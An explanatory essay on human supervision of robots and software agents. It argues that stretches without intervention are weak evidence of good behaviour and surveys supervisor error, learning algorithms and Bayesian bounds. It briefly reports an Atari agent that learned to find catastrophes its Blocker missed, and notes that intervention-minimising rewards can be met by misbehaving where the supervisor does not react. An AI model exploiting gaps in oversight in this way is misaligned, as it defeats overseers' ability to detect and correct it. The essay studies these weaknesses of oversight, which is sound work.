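# Why the absence of human intervention is weak evidence that an agent's behaviour was acceptable

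## What an agent's record shows when nobody intervenes

Many autonomous machines work while a person watches and can stop them. A driver sits at the wheel of an automated test car, an operator follows a pavement robot through its cameras, and a programmer watches a software agent edit files. The record of such a session contains the moments when the person stepped in and, usually at much greater length, everything the machine did without intervention. How strongly a lack of intervention suggests acceptable behaviour depends on how likely the person was to step in if something had gone wrong. People can fail to step in because they are looking elsewhere, misread the scene or reach the controls too late. Even so, those who train or assess these machines often count the absence of intervention as approval.

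### Agents, rewards and supervisors

An *agent* is anything that takes in the state of its surroundings and acts on them. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) lists robots, automobiles, drones and game players as examples, with typical actions such as braking or turning a robot arm. The agent's *policy* is the rule that links situations to actions. Textbooks write it as π(u | x), the probability of taking action u in state x. Engineers rarely write this rule by hand. In reinforcement learning, a family of training methods, they supply a *reward*, a number that scores what the agent does, and a training program adjusts the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

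A reward scores only the present step. A delivery robot that brakes for a pedestrian loses a few seconds and perhaps a little reward, but it avoids a collision that would reduce its reward far more. Training programs therefore often estimate the value of a state, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as the reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. This estimate, the agent's *learned value*, can be wrong. If nobody marks a dangerous shortcut as dangerous, its learned value stays too high and the agent keeps taking it.

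The *supervisor* is the person who watches the agent and can stop it or take control, and an *intervention* is either of those actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, uses "intervention" more broadly, to include flagging a case or retraining a system. Its account of the supervisor's work also fits the narrower sense used here. The supervisor monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, and then intervenes or does nothing. A *silent stretch* is a period in which the agent acted and the supervisor did not intervene. It may come from a supervisor who completed all these steps and chose to do nothing, or from one who never got past monitoring.

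### A delivery robot and its log

Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 manoeuvres on city pavements under one supervisor, who watches through its cameras and can halt it. Twenty of the manoeuvres are *problems*, meaning that she would have stopped them if she had been paying full attention and had full information and enough time. The *problem rate*, p, is then 2%. She stops 12 of the 20 in time, so her *catch rate*, d, is 60%. She also halts about 10 of the 980 acceptable manoeuvres, perhaps because a swerve round a puddle alarmed her, so her *false-stop rate*, f, is 1%. The figures are made up for easy arithmetic.

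| | Stopped | Not stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Acceptable manoeuvres | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| All manoeuvres | 22 | 978 | 1,000 |

Someone who opens the log sees only the bottom row. A reviewer can sort the 22 stops into 12 justified and 10 needless ones, because each stop marks a place to look. But the eight missed problems are unmarked among the 978 manoeuvres that nobody stopped, and finding them would mean watching all 978.

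A fault counts as a problem only if the supervisor would object to it after a careful second look, so eight is a lenient count of the faults that passed without intervention.

Real supervisors are also less reliable than this one when they intervene. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it trained on three tasks. They tended to intervene when the robot's progress stalled, and a reference measure of action quality rated their correction above the robot's action in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. The first finding also matters for interpreting silence, because a supervisor who responds mainly to stalling will catch a robot stuck at a kerb but may not stop one that is moving briskly too close to a pushchair.

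### The steps from looking to acting

Before a problem leads to an intervention, the supervisor has to look, notice, judge the problem serious, decide to act, and act in time. Say the robot is about to cut across a cyclist. The supervisor may be messaging a colleague. She may be watching the screen while the cyclist is outside the camera's view or hard to pick out in a busy picture. She may see the cyclist and assume the robot will yield, as it has all morning. She may think the situation dangerous but hesitate, unsure whether stopping the robot in the cycle lane would be worse. Or she may press the button half a second after the robot has pulled out. Only the last case leaves a stop in the log, and that stop comes too late to count towards the catch rate.

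Gaube and colleagues arrive at much the same conditions from the literature on automation. The relevant cues must be available to the supervisor, who must detect them and interpret them correctly. The supervisor must also be able to act, and intervening must be feasible, which depends on the effort, the cost and the time left, among other things.

The supervisor stops a problem in time only if all five steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If she gets each step right nine times out of ten, given that she got the earlier ones right, she stops about 59% of problems in time (0.9⁵). Even a careful supervisor who is good at every step can therefore have the catch rate in the example.

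In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the visible tests. The instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functionality. Of the 71 usable cases with a planted defect, 65 included some checking beyond the compulsory tests. In 40, the participant checked for a risk that the task's requirements raised. The check produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, and the participant recognised what the evidence meant in 30 and fixed the defect in 26. Participants fixed two more defects after other kinds of inspection, for a total of 28 out of 71, or 39%.

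The biggest drop, from 65 to 40, came after people had already started checking. Most of those who got no further had done a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases the evidence was on the screen and the participant did not see what it implied. Asking people how sure they were would not have helped much, since participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 missed cases with a rating.

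The 39% figure is a weak guide to other settings, because the defects were planted, the tasks were short, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants also reviewed finished code at their own pace, which a person watching a moving robot cannot do. The study does show that some problems are lost at every step, including steps where the person looks busy and attentive.

A supervisor can be looking at a problem and still fail to intervene in time. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers on a test track supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes, after which the car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in the way. The automation did not react. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object, although the researchers had explained the system's limits and reminded them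 to supervise.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the videos of these 76 drivers and timed the first sign of surprise, hands on the wheel, steering and braking. Drivers who crashed were generally later on every measure, and some hit the object without having touched the wheel. Afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, and 77% said they had not realised they needed to act or had realised it too late. People who have just crashed may rationalise what they did, so these percentages deserve some caution. But the videos, which do not depend on memory, show drivers who had looked and had not responded. Until the last moments before impact, a log of those drivers' inputs would have shown no intervention, just as it would on an uneventful drive.

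### Approval, tolerance and misses

Silence can mean that the supervisor saw the manoeuvre and approved of it. It can also mean a miss, when the manoeuvre was a problem but one of the five steps failed. In a middle case, tolerance, the supervisor saw a mediocre manoeuvre and let it go. For example, the delivery robot waits 20 seconds at an empty crossing or scrapes along a hedge, and stopping it isn't worth the trouble. Such a manoeuvre is not a problem as defined above, so it is counted among the 970 acceptable ones, and the record doesn't distinguish it from a good one.

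Operators seem to become more tolerant with experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels and ran into trouble at set points. Everyone watched the same recorded runs and could intervene once per run, by giving the robot a new waypoint. Novices intervened earliest. People with intermediate or extensive experience waited until closer to the point of failure. The researchers attributed this to familiarity, which led these participants to give the robot time to recover. Only five participants were in the most experienced group, and the limit of one intervention per run gave people a reason to wait. Still, an experienced operator who doesn't intervene while the robot struggles is counting on it to recover, so it is a mistake to label those seconds as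 approved behaviour.

When a supervisor doesn't intervene, it is hard to tell from outside whether they are being patient or not paying attention. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models the supervisor as someone who steps in once accumulated error passes a threshold, α. A focused expert has a low α and reacts promptly, while a distracted one has a high α and responds only to critical errors, or not at all. But a high α would describe a relaxed, fully attentive supervisor just as well. The relaxed supervisor's silence is stronger evidence that the agent made no critical errors, because the distracted one may not have been watching.

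Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, wrote this ambiguity into a formula. In their model a trainer first judges whether the agent's action was right, with a probability ε of judging wrongly, and then chooses whether to respond at all. The trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action that seemed right and μ⁻ after one that seemed wrong. A supervisor who can stop the agent but never praises it has μ⁺ = 1, and for her the probability of silence after a wrong action comes to

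ε + (1 − ε)μ⁻.

The first term covers misses, the wrong actions that the trainer took for right ones, and the second covers tolerance, the actions she recognised as wrong but let pass. Only the sum of the two can be inferred from her silence. In the model, a count of needless stops would help to separate them, but only because the trainer is assumed to misjudge right and wrong actions equally often. That assumption fails for a supervisor who glances away, because nearly all her errors are wrong actions that she misses.

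The same paper contains the best reason for giving silence some weight. A dog whose trainer rewards good behaviour with treats and rarely punishes can infer from a withheld treat that it did the wrong thing, whereas silence from a trainer who only punishes means that the dog did well. A supervisor with a stop button is like the second trainer, so her silence leans towards approval. But people rarely teach this way when they can choose. Across 227 training sessions with virtual agents, Loftin and colleagues classed 125 as focused on reward, 93 as balanced and only 6 as focused on punishment. In the other 3, the trainer rarely responded.

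Whether people intervene also depends on the machine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, noted that methods for learning from corrections can treat the lack of an intervention as an endorsement, and tested the assumptions behind this on 60 people. Each person supervised a robot arm through 64 placements of coloured shapes and could push the arm towards the right hole. The arm was set to succeed in 75% of trials for some participants and 25% for others. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent arm and were more prone to correct the competent one needlessly. The researchers had expected people to trust the better arm and so miss more of its errors. The poor arm needed correcting in 48 of the 64 trials, and each correction took physical effort, so weariness or resignation may explain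 part of the result.

### One log, three robots

The delivery robot's log contains 22 stops, 12 of which a reviewer finds justified, and 978 manoeuvres that nobody stopped. Two other robots could produce the same counts. One might make 12 problem manoeuvres under a supervisor who catches them all and also stops 10 good ones, which leaves no problems among the 978. The other might make 120 problem manoeuvres under a supervisor who catches one in ten and also stops 10 good ones, which leaves 108 problems among the 978. A reviewer could not tell the three robots apart by studying the stops.

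How strongly a lack of intervention suggests acceptable behaviour depends on how often the supervisor catches problems. If she catches every problem, a lack of intervention means there were none. If she is no more likely to stop a problem than an acceptable manoeuvre, it gives no information about which occurred. Most supervision falls between these extremes, so a lack of intervention is some evidence of acceptable behaviour, and Bayes' rule can quantify how much. But even a supervisor who catches every problem may tolerate imperfect behaviour, such as a robot dawdling at every empty crossing. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) starts from the premise that avoiding interventions does not single out one correct policy.

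## How learning algorithms use stretches without intervention

An engineer using the delivery robot's log to improve its policy has to decide what to do with the 978 manoeuvres that nobody stopped. Researchers have tried discarding such steps, labelling them safe, rewarding them, and modelling why the supervisor did nothing. Each choice assumes something about how reliably the supervisor steps in.

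Most of these methods grew out of *imitation learning*, in which a program learns a policy by copying a person. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, records an expert doing the task and fits a policy to the recorded situations and actions. The learner's small errors lead it into situations the expert never visited, where it has nothing to copy and makes larger errors. In DAgger, a 2011 method, the learner acts and the expert then labels each situation it reached with the action she would have taken. This requires a lot of labelling, which she does without being in control of the machine. Watching and taking over when necessary is easier for her, but it leaves most steps without a label.

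### Learning from the corrections alone

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) discards the stretches without intervention ("HG" stands for human-gated). The learner drives until the expert judges that it has left the *permitted set*, the situations she considers safe. She then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The program adds only her actions during the recovery to the training data. If she misses a problem, the program therefore doesn't mislabel the learner's actions as acceptable, but it also records no correction for them.

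Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each policy started with 10,000 expert labels and received up to 2,000 more in each of five further rounds. On a real test car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the behavioural cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little data from the car to draw firm statistical conclusions from these differences.

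The method still depends on the supervisor's vigilance. It also estimates which situations are dangerous, using disagreement among several neural networks to measure the learner's uncertainty. The danger threshold is the average uncertainty recorded at the last quarter of the takeovers. Raising that threshold by a fairly small factor made dangerous parts of the road count as safe, so an expert who takes over late could set it too high. In a footnote, the researchers rule out the method where the expert cannot quickly recognise and react to unsafe situations.

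### The case for using silence

In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) constructed a small example in which a learner fails because it ignores stretches without intervention. A robot at a fork can go left, to a place where the expert always takes over, or right, where she never needs to. A learner that trains only on her corrections can copy them perfectly, with zero training error, and still go left every time, because its data doesn't identify the left turn as the mistake.

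Stretches without intervention could have helped here. They make up nearly all of the delivery robot's log and require no work from the supervisor beyond the watching she already does. Just over 99% of the unstopped manoeuvres in that log were acceptable. These stretches also cover ordinary operation, whereas a policy trained only on recoveries gets many examples of swerving and very few of steady driving.

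A lack of intervention is also informative because the supervisor could have taken over at any moment. If she was watching and did not, she decided the robot was doing well enough. That is sufficient for many tasks, such as steering around a park bench, because there are several good ways to do them. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) give the example of a household robot learning to load a dishwasher. They argue that its owner, by choosing not to take over, informs the robot that its actions in those intervals were already good enough.

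This is a strong argument, and the condition that the supervisor was watching is its weak point.

### Silence as a safe label

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to learn from both human interventions and their absence. A person watched an agent play a slowed-down game and blocked any action that was about to cause a "catastrophe". The program stored every situation and action with a label for whether the person had blocked it. The researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. After about 4.5 hours of human oversight, the Blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

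Labelling an unblocked action "safe" meant only that it wasn't catastrophic. The supervisor was supposed to let merely poor actions through, as a driving instructor lets a learner drive too slowly. This makes the label easier to get right, because the supervisor doesn't have to judge every mediocre action.

Two of the researchers watched agents play three Atari games. They counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle in Pong came close to the bottom of the screen, if the agent in Space Invaders shot its own defensive barriers, or if the agent in Road Runner lost a life on the first level. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

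An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, so it had an incentive to find deaths that the Blocker would miss. After 16 million frames it found one, by waiting in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The researchers don't say what kind of label mistakes they found, so some may have been needless blocks rather than misses. They also corrected the Space Invaders labels by hand, so one of the two perfect results relied on rechecking the record.

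The same experiments showed that the absence of intervention becomes less informative as the agent improves. The Blocker for Pong needed about 120 examples of catastrophes. The person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so collecting the examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues calculated that collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days, nearly all of it spent watching acceptable play.

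The agent's good behaviour in Pong did not last while training continued. After it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the forbidden action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers turned learning off, it attempted the action much less often, which suggests that new training was overwriting what it had learned earlier. A stretch without intervention is evidence about the policy that was running at the time, and a learning agent may have a different policy an hour later.

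### Silence as good enough

Spencer and colleagues use silence to shape the learner's scores. Their program, EIL, learns a function Q(s, a) that scores action a in situation s. Here Q is a cost, so a high score is bad, and the robot picks the action with the lowest score. The record of each run gives the program three kinds of constraint:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the steps of a silent stretch, up to shortly before any takeover.
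- Q(s, a) > B for the last few steps before a takeover.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for each action a that the expert took while in control, compared with every alternative a′.

B is a fixed threshold, set to 0. If a step without intervention scores above B, the program penalises the policy in proportion to the excess, and if it scores below B there is no penalty. The learner therefore doesn't have to copy what it did while nobody intervened, as long as it keeps the scores of those actions below B. A robot that dawdles at an empty crossing satisfies the constraint but remains free to learn something better.

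The method assumes that the expert has a fixed standard for acceptable behaviour, never intervenes while the robot meets it, and takes over as soon as the robot falls short. In the terms of the delivery-robot example, it assumes a catch rate of 100% and a false-stop rate of zero.

Spencer and colleagues trained a one-tenth-scale car to take a sharp right turn while a person supervised it. The table shows how many samples each method needed before the car stopped colliding, and how jerky the steering was after 24 rounds of training.

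| | Samples of expert control | All samples | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

On the real car, EIL drove more smoothly than HG-DAgger but needed more samples to reach collision-free driving, so learning from the stretches without intervention did not save the expert any work. Spencer and colleagues explain that HG-DAgger learned mostly from jerky recoveries, whereas EIL also treated the smooth stretches as approved. HG-DAgger amounts to EIL without the first two constraints, so the comparison isolates fairly well what these stretches and their timing add. But the test was small, covering one corner, and the researchers had told the expert to intervene as consistently as possible.

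Further experiments varied how readily a simulated expert intervened. When the expert intervened at the slightest fault, the learner made too few mistakes to learn from and needed more of the expert's time. When the expert hardly ever intervened, the learner got neither corrections nor useful constraints. The best results came from a level of intervention between the two.

Spencer and colleagues used a neural network as the supervisor in a car-racing game. It often gave very different scores to similar situations, so some bad situations passed as good and some good ones as bad. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving, which Spencer and colleagues take as an indication of how a novice human supervisor might affect the system. Because the errors ran in both directions, the result doesn't isolate the effect of missed problems, but HG-DAgger's plateau suggests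 that discarding the steps without intervention doesn't protect against an inconsistent supervisor.

Some other methods train the policy to copy robot actions that the human didn't stop. Korkmaz and Bıyık describe two, IWR and Sirius, which train on both these actions and the human's corrections, and weight each kind using rules of thumb. Both methods rely on a stronger assumption than EIL does, because they treat a tolerated action as one worth repeating.

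### Silence as a reward of zero

A supervisor may be good at noticing trouble and poor at fixing it. When a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, her braking shows that something went wrong earlier, but it doesn't show the car how to drive. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) builds its method on this difference. The step just before an intervention gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then uses all the steps, including those without an intervention, to search for a policy that triggers as few interventions as possible.

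Under this rule, the learned value of a situation is minus the expected number of future interventions, with later ones counting for less. The highest possible value is zero, which the robot can reach by behaving well or by misbehaving where the supervisor doesn't react.

Luo and colleagues' method needs the supervisor to intervene more often on bad actions than on good ones, but it does not need her corrections to be good. In their simulations, she intervenes with probability 0.95 if the action she would take is better than the agent's by more than a set margin, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. They compared this supervisor with one who intervened at random moments. The scores below are averages over supervisors of different skill, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100.

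| Simulated task | Informed interventions | Random interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic hand turning a pen | 77.8 | 35.1 |
| Two-legged walker | 103.8 | 67.1 |
| Hopper | 108.5 | 90.9 |

When interventions are random, their absence gives no information about the agent's behaviour, and the learned policies are worse. The drop in performance on the hopper task is modest, perhaps because the agent could also learn from a small set of starting data and the supervisor's own actions. Well-timed interventions therefore don't account for all of the method's good scores. In another test, Luo and colleagues made the supervisor less accurate at judging which actions were good, and the resulting policies got worse.

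They also had a person supervise a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, succeeding every time after six rounds and about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds. Both tasks were short and took place in plain view of an attentive operator. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated supervisor, which had a 95% chance of reacting to a bad action, may not fully represent real people.

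### Silence without a label of its own

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) treats actions that the human lets pass as compatible with her wishes, but does not mark them as good. Its method, PVP4Real, sets values only where she intervenes, pulling the learned value of her action towards +1 and that of the action the robot would have taken towards −1. It also trains the policy to copy her action.

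Silent steps get their values from later steps, through *temporal-difference learning*. The target value for a step is the value of the best action in the next situation, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a silent step leads to a situation where the human has demonstrated an action worth 1. The target for the silent step is then 0.9, and the target for the step before it is 0.81. Because the rule uses the best action available next, including the human's correction, a silent step loses no value merely because a takeover followed. EIL and RLIF instead penalise the steps that lead up to an intervention.

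Peng and colleagues object that EIL needs a carefully tuned setting to decide which silent steps to trust, and that imitating unreliable robot actions one step at a time may compound errors. PVP4Real avoids the first problem by treating all silent steps alike. It stores them separately from the human's steps and draws equally from both stores during training, so that the more numerous silent steps do not outweigh the corrections.

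A four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot each learned from about seven minutes of supervision. In a corridor, the policy learned from camera images alone to move straight, avoid static obstacles, avoid a walking person and make emergency stops, with success rates between 85% and 100% over 20 trials of each skill. Behavioural cloning with about the same amount of human demonstration had success rates between 25% and 60%. The comparison shows the benefit of supervising the robot while it learns, but not how much the steps without intervention contributed.

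In a driving simulator, PVP4Real completed more of the task than EIL and needed fewer interventions. The supervisor was a trained program that took over whenever the agent's action was sufficiently unlikely under the program's own policy. It monitored the agent continuously, so the experiment could not show how the method performs when the supervisor misses problems.

### Modelling why the supervisor did nothing

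Loftin and colleagues modelled trainers whose silence can mean approval or disapproval, and based two learning algorithms, SABL and I-SABL, on that model. Both interpret silence according to the trainer's style, which SABL is given and I-SABL infers during the session.

What a learner can infer from silence depends heavily on the trainer's style. Suppose a trainer misjudges one action in ten. If she rewards 90% of the actions she judges right and ignores 90% of those she judges wrong (μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9), she stays silent after 18% of right actions and 82% of wrong ones. If she instead ignores 90% of the actions she judges right and punishes 90% of those she judges wrong, the two percentages swap. If she responds to 90% of both, she stays silent after 10% of right actions and 10% of wrong ones, so the learner can infer nothing from her silence.

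An earlier method called Policy Shaping assumes this last case for every trainer, so it treats actions without feedback as uninformative about what the trainer wants. In user studies, Loftin and colleagues found their algorithms could learn from less feedback than algorithms that treat feedback as a numerical reward. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* also includes evidence that an algorithm can learn significantly faster if it interprets the lack of feedback correctly. A trainer's style also depends on the controls. If the delivery robot's operator had a thumbs-up button beside the stop button and often used it, a manoeuvre that got neither response might well be one she disliked.

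Korkmaz and Bıyık model the decision to intervene in more detail. Given the action a_h that the supervisor would take herself, the probability that she intervenes is

Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c).

In this formula Q measures how good an action is, so higher values are now better. The second term is how good she expects the robot's action a_r to be, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The model then averages over the actions she might take. If her action would be 1 unit better than the robot's and intervening takes no effort, she intervenes with probability 0.84. If intervening takes 2 units of effort, the probability falls to 0.16, and the fact that she didn't intervene is only weak evidence that the robot did well.

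The formula uses the action she expects from the robot, because in practice she has to decide before she sees what it does. When the supervisor assumes that the robot will yield to the cyclist, for example, her silence is better evidence of her expectations than of what the robot then does. MILE trains one neural network to model the human's expectations and another to be the robot's policy, and fits both to the record of when she did and did not intervene.

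In simulation, MILE matched or beat the five alternatives on all four tasks, but it had an advantage because the simulated humans intervened according to the same model that MILE fits. The evidence from people is more persuasive. With MILE, a real robot arm learned to put an octagonal block through the matching hole with 80% success after four rounds of three supervised attempts, while the other imitation methods improved little.

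Korkmaz and Bıyık also asked 10 people to supervise the arm, and tried to predict when they would intervene. They intervened around 30–40% of the time. MILE's predictions were better than always guessing "no intervention" and better than those of a neural network without the explicit model of the human's choice.

The model covers only the present moment, so it cannot represent a supervisor who stays silent while waiting to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do. The formula has terms for effort and expectation but none for inattention. If the supervisor is silent because she is answering a message, the model can only account for her silence as low expected benefit, high effort or chance.

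### What each method needs from the supervisor

*UniIntervene++* (2026) proposes automating part of the supervisor's job. A second program, which learns alongside the robot, decides when to intervene and what corrections to make, while human takeover remains as a safety backstop. The paper notes that existing systems, including HG-DAgger and RLIF, generally leave monitoring and timing to the operator. The assumptions below are about how the operator does those two tasks.

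| Method | Use of a silent step | What the supervisor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (Kelly and colleagues) | Discarded | Recognise danger and react quickly |
| Blocker (Saunders and colleagues) | Labelled "not blocked" | Block every catastrophic action |
| EIL (Spencer and colleagues) | Cost held at or below B | Apply one standard consistently, without delay |
| RLIF (Luo and colleagues) | Reward of 0 | Intervene more often on bad actions than on good ones |
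| PVP4Real (Peng and colleagues) | Value passed back from later steps | Let pass only acceptable actions, and demonstrate good ones |
| SABL (Loftin and colleagues) | Evidence for or against, depending on the trainer's style | Follow a stable style of feedback |
| MILE (Korkmaz and Bıyık) | Evidence that stepping in wasn't worth the effort | Know how the robot tends to behave |

RLIF's requirement is the easiest to meet, since a supervisor who catches only one problem in ten still satisfies it if she stops an even smaller share of good actions. Meeting it guarantees only that the signal points in the right direction. The experiments behind these methods mostly used simulated supervisors of fixed reliability, or people who watched for a short time, such as about 20 minutes for RLIF's peg task and seven for PVP4Real. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch for 4.5 hours, and they later had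 to correct the labels.

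## How much a stretch without intervention should change one's belief

If a supervisor meets RLIF's requirement, her silence counts in the agent's favour, and Bayes' rule shows by how much.

### A single manoeuvre

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. To get the odds that an unstopped manoeuvre was a problem, take the odds for any manoeuvre and multiply them by a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often problems pass without intervention with how often acceptable manoeuvres do. The supervisor misses a problem with probability 1 − d and leaves an acceptable manoeuvre alone with probability 1 − f, so

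likelihood ratio = (1 − d)/(1 − f).

The delivery robot's supervisor catches 60% of problems and needlessly stops 1% of acceptable manoeuvres, so silence is 0.4/0.99, or about 0.40, times as likely when there is a problem as when the manoeuvre is acceptable. Multiplying the starting odds of a problem, 20 to 980 or about 0.020, by this ratio gives about 0.008. Silence therefore lowers the chance that a manoeuvre was a problem from 2% to 0.8%, which agrees with the count of 8 in 978. The table shows the same calculation for a worse and a better supervisor, and for a robot early in its training that gets one manoeuvre in five wrong.

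| Catch rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a problem after silence, if it was 2% before | The same, if it was 20% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.81 | 1.6% | 17% |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.1% | 1% |

If a supervisor catches 20% of problems, a stretch without intervention should hardly change one's belief about whether a problem occurred. The chance of a problem after such a stretch may be low more because the robot rarely causes problems (the chance was only 2% to begin with) than because the supervisor didn't intervene.

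A stop should change belief much more than silence does. Its likelihood ratio is d/f, here about 60, which raises the chance of a problem from 2% to 55%, whereas silence cuts the odds of a problem by a factor of only 2.5.

Inferring that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false is called the argument from ignorance, and textbooks treat it as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, hold that some versions of it are legitimate probabilistic reasoning, and that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. Inferring approval from a lack of intervention is also weak rather than unsound.

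### Why 0.8% and 40% are both right

The eight missed problems are 0.8% of the unstopped manoeuvres but 40% of all the problems, so the two figures can give very different impressions of the same log.

Of the 978 unstopped manoeuvres, 0.8% were problems, so an engineer who labels them all as acceptable will get that share of her labels wrong. Of all the problems, 40% went unstopped, which matters to a safety manager who relies on the supervisor to prevent harm or who wants to estimate the problem rate from the log. If he counts only the 12 justified stops, he gets 1.2%, and he has to divide by the 60% catch rate to recover the true 2%.

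The 0.8% also shrinks when the robot improves, even if the supervisor doesn't. Suppose the problem rate falls to 0.2% and her catch rate stays at 60% (though catch rates tend to drop as errors become rare). Then only 0.08% of the manoeuvres she doesn't stop are problems, but she still misses 40% of the problems.

Epidemiologists face the safety manager's difficulty when they check whether a disease has nearly vanished from a region using a blood test that makes mistakes. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, on a tapeworm infection, gives the expected number of positive tests from the number of people tested, the prevalence and the test's two error rates. In the robot's terms, the expected number of stops is

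n[f + (d − f)p].

With n = 1,000, f = 1%, d = 60% and p = 2%, this comes to 22, the number in the log. Someone who has only the 22 has one equation with three unknowns, so very different robots can produce the same log.

### A long record without a stop

Whoever decides whether to let the robot out alone cares less about any single manoeuvre than about the policy's problem rate. Suppose the log contains n manoeuvres and no stops at all. To keep the algebra short, suppose also that the supervisor never stops an acceptable manoeuvre, and that the problems and the misses are independent of one another. Each manoeuvre then leads to a stop with probability pd, and the whole record stays free of stops with probability (1 − pd)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the problem rate is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly

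p = 3/(nd).

If the supervisor catches everything, d is 1 and the bound is 3/n, which doctors know as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, give the rule for more than 30 patients. They urged surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no complications or have not yet had a disaster themselves. For 1,000 manoeuvres without a stop, the bound is 0.3% if the supervisor catches every problem, 0.5% if she catches 60% and 1.5% if she catches 20%.

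Littlewood and Strigini derived the same correction for software in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (1997), written for the European Space Agency. They call whatever decides if a test run was correct an "oracle". Its "coverage" is the probability that it rejects a run that really failed, which corresponds to the catch rate d, and its probability of false alarms corresponds to the false-stop rate. They warn that unrecognised failures make testing a misleading way to assess software. To correct for this, they replace the failure probability θ in the standard formulas with Oθ, where O is the coverage. For a test with no observed failures, that gives 3/(nd).

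For any claim that a drug or other treatment caused no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting them were (d), and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long (n). *Missing data as data* gives a similar example from crime statistics, where an absence of reported burglaries is more convincing if 99% of a city's people responded than if 10% did.

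More watching can make up for a low catch rate, as long as the misses are independent. In ecology, *Detecting target species* calculates how many samples a survey needs before it can conclude that a species is absent. If observers overlook a share δ of the individuals in their samples, the survey needs 1/(1 − δ) times as many samples. The delivery robot's supervisor overlooks 40% of problems, so she would have to watch about 1,670 manoeuvres to support the same bound as a supervisor who catches every problem and watches 1,000.

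European assessors did this kind of calculation for scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep and goats, in *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*. For 2016 they estimated the sensitivity of the country's whole surveillance system at 0.985 if the laboratory test detects 90% of infected animals, and at 0.835 if it detects only half. The system is more sensitive than the test because it covers many animals, so if the test misses one infected sheep it may still detect another.

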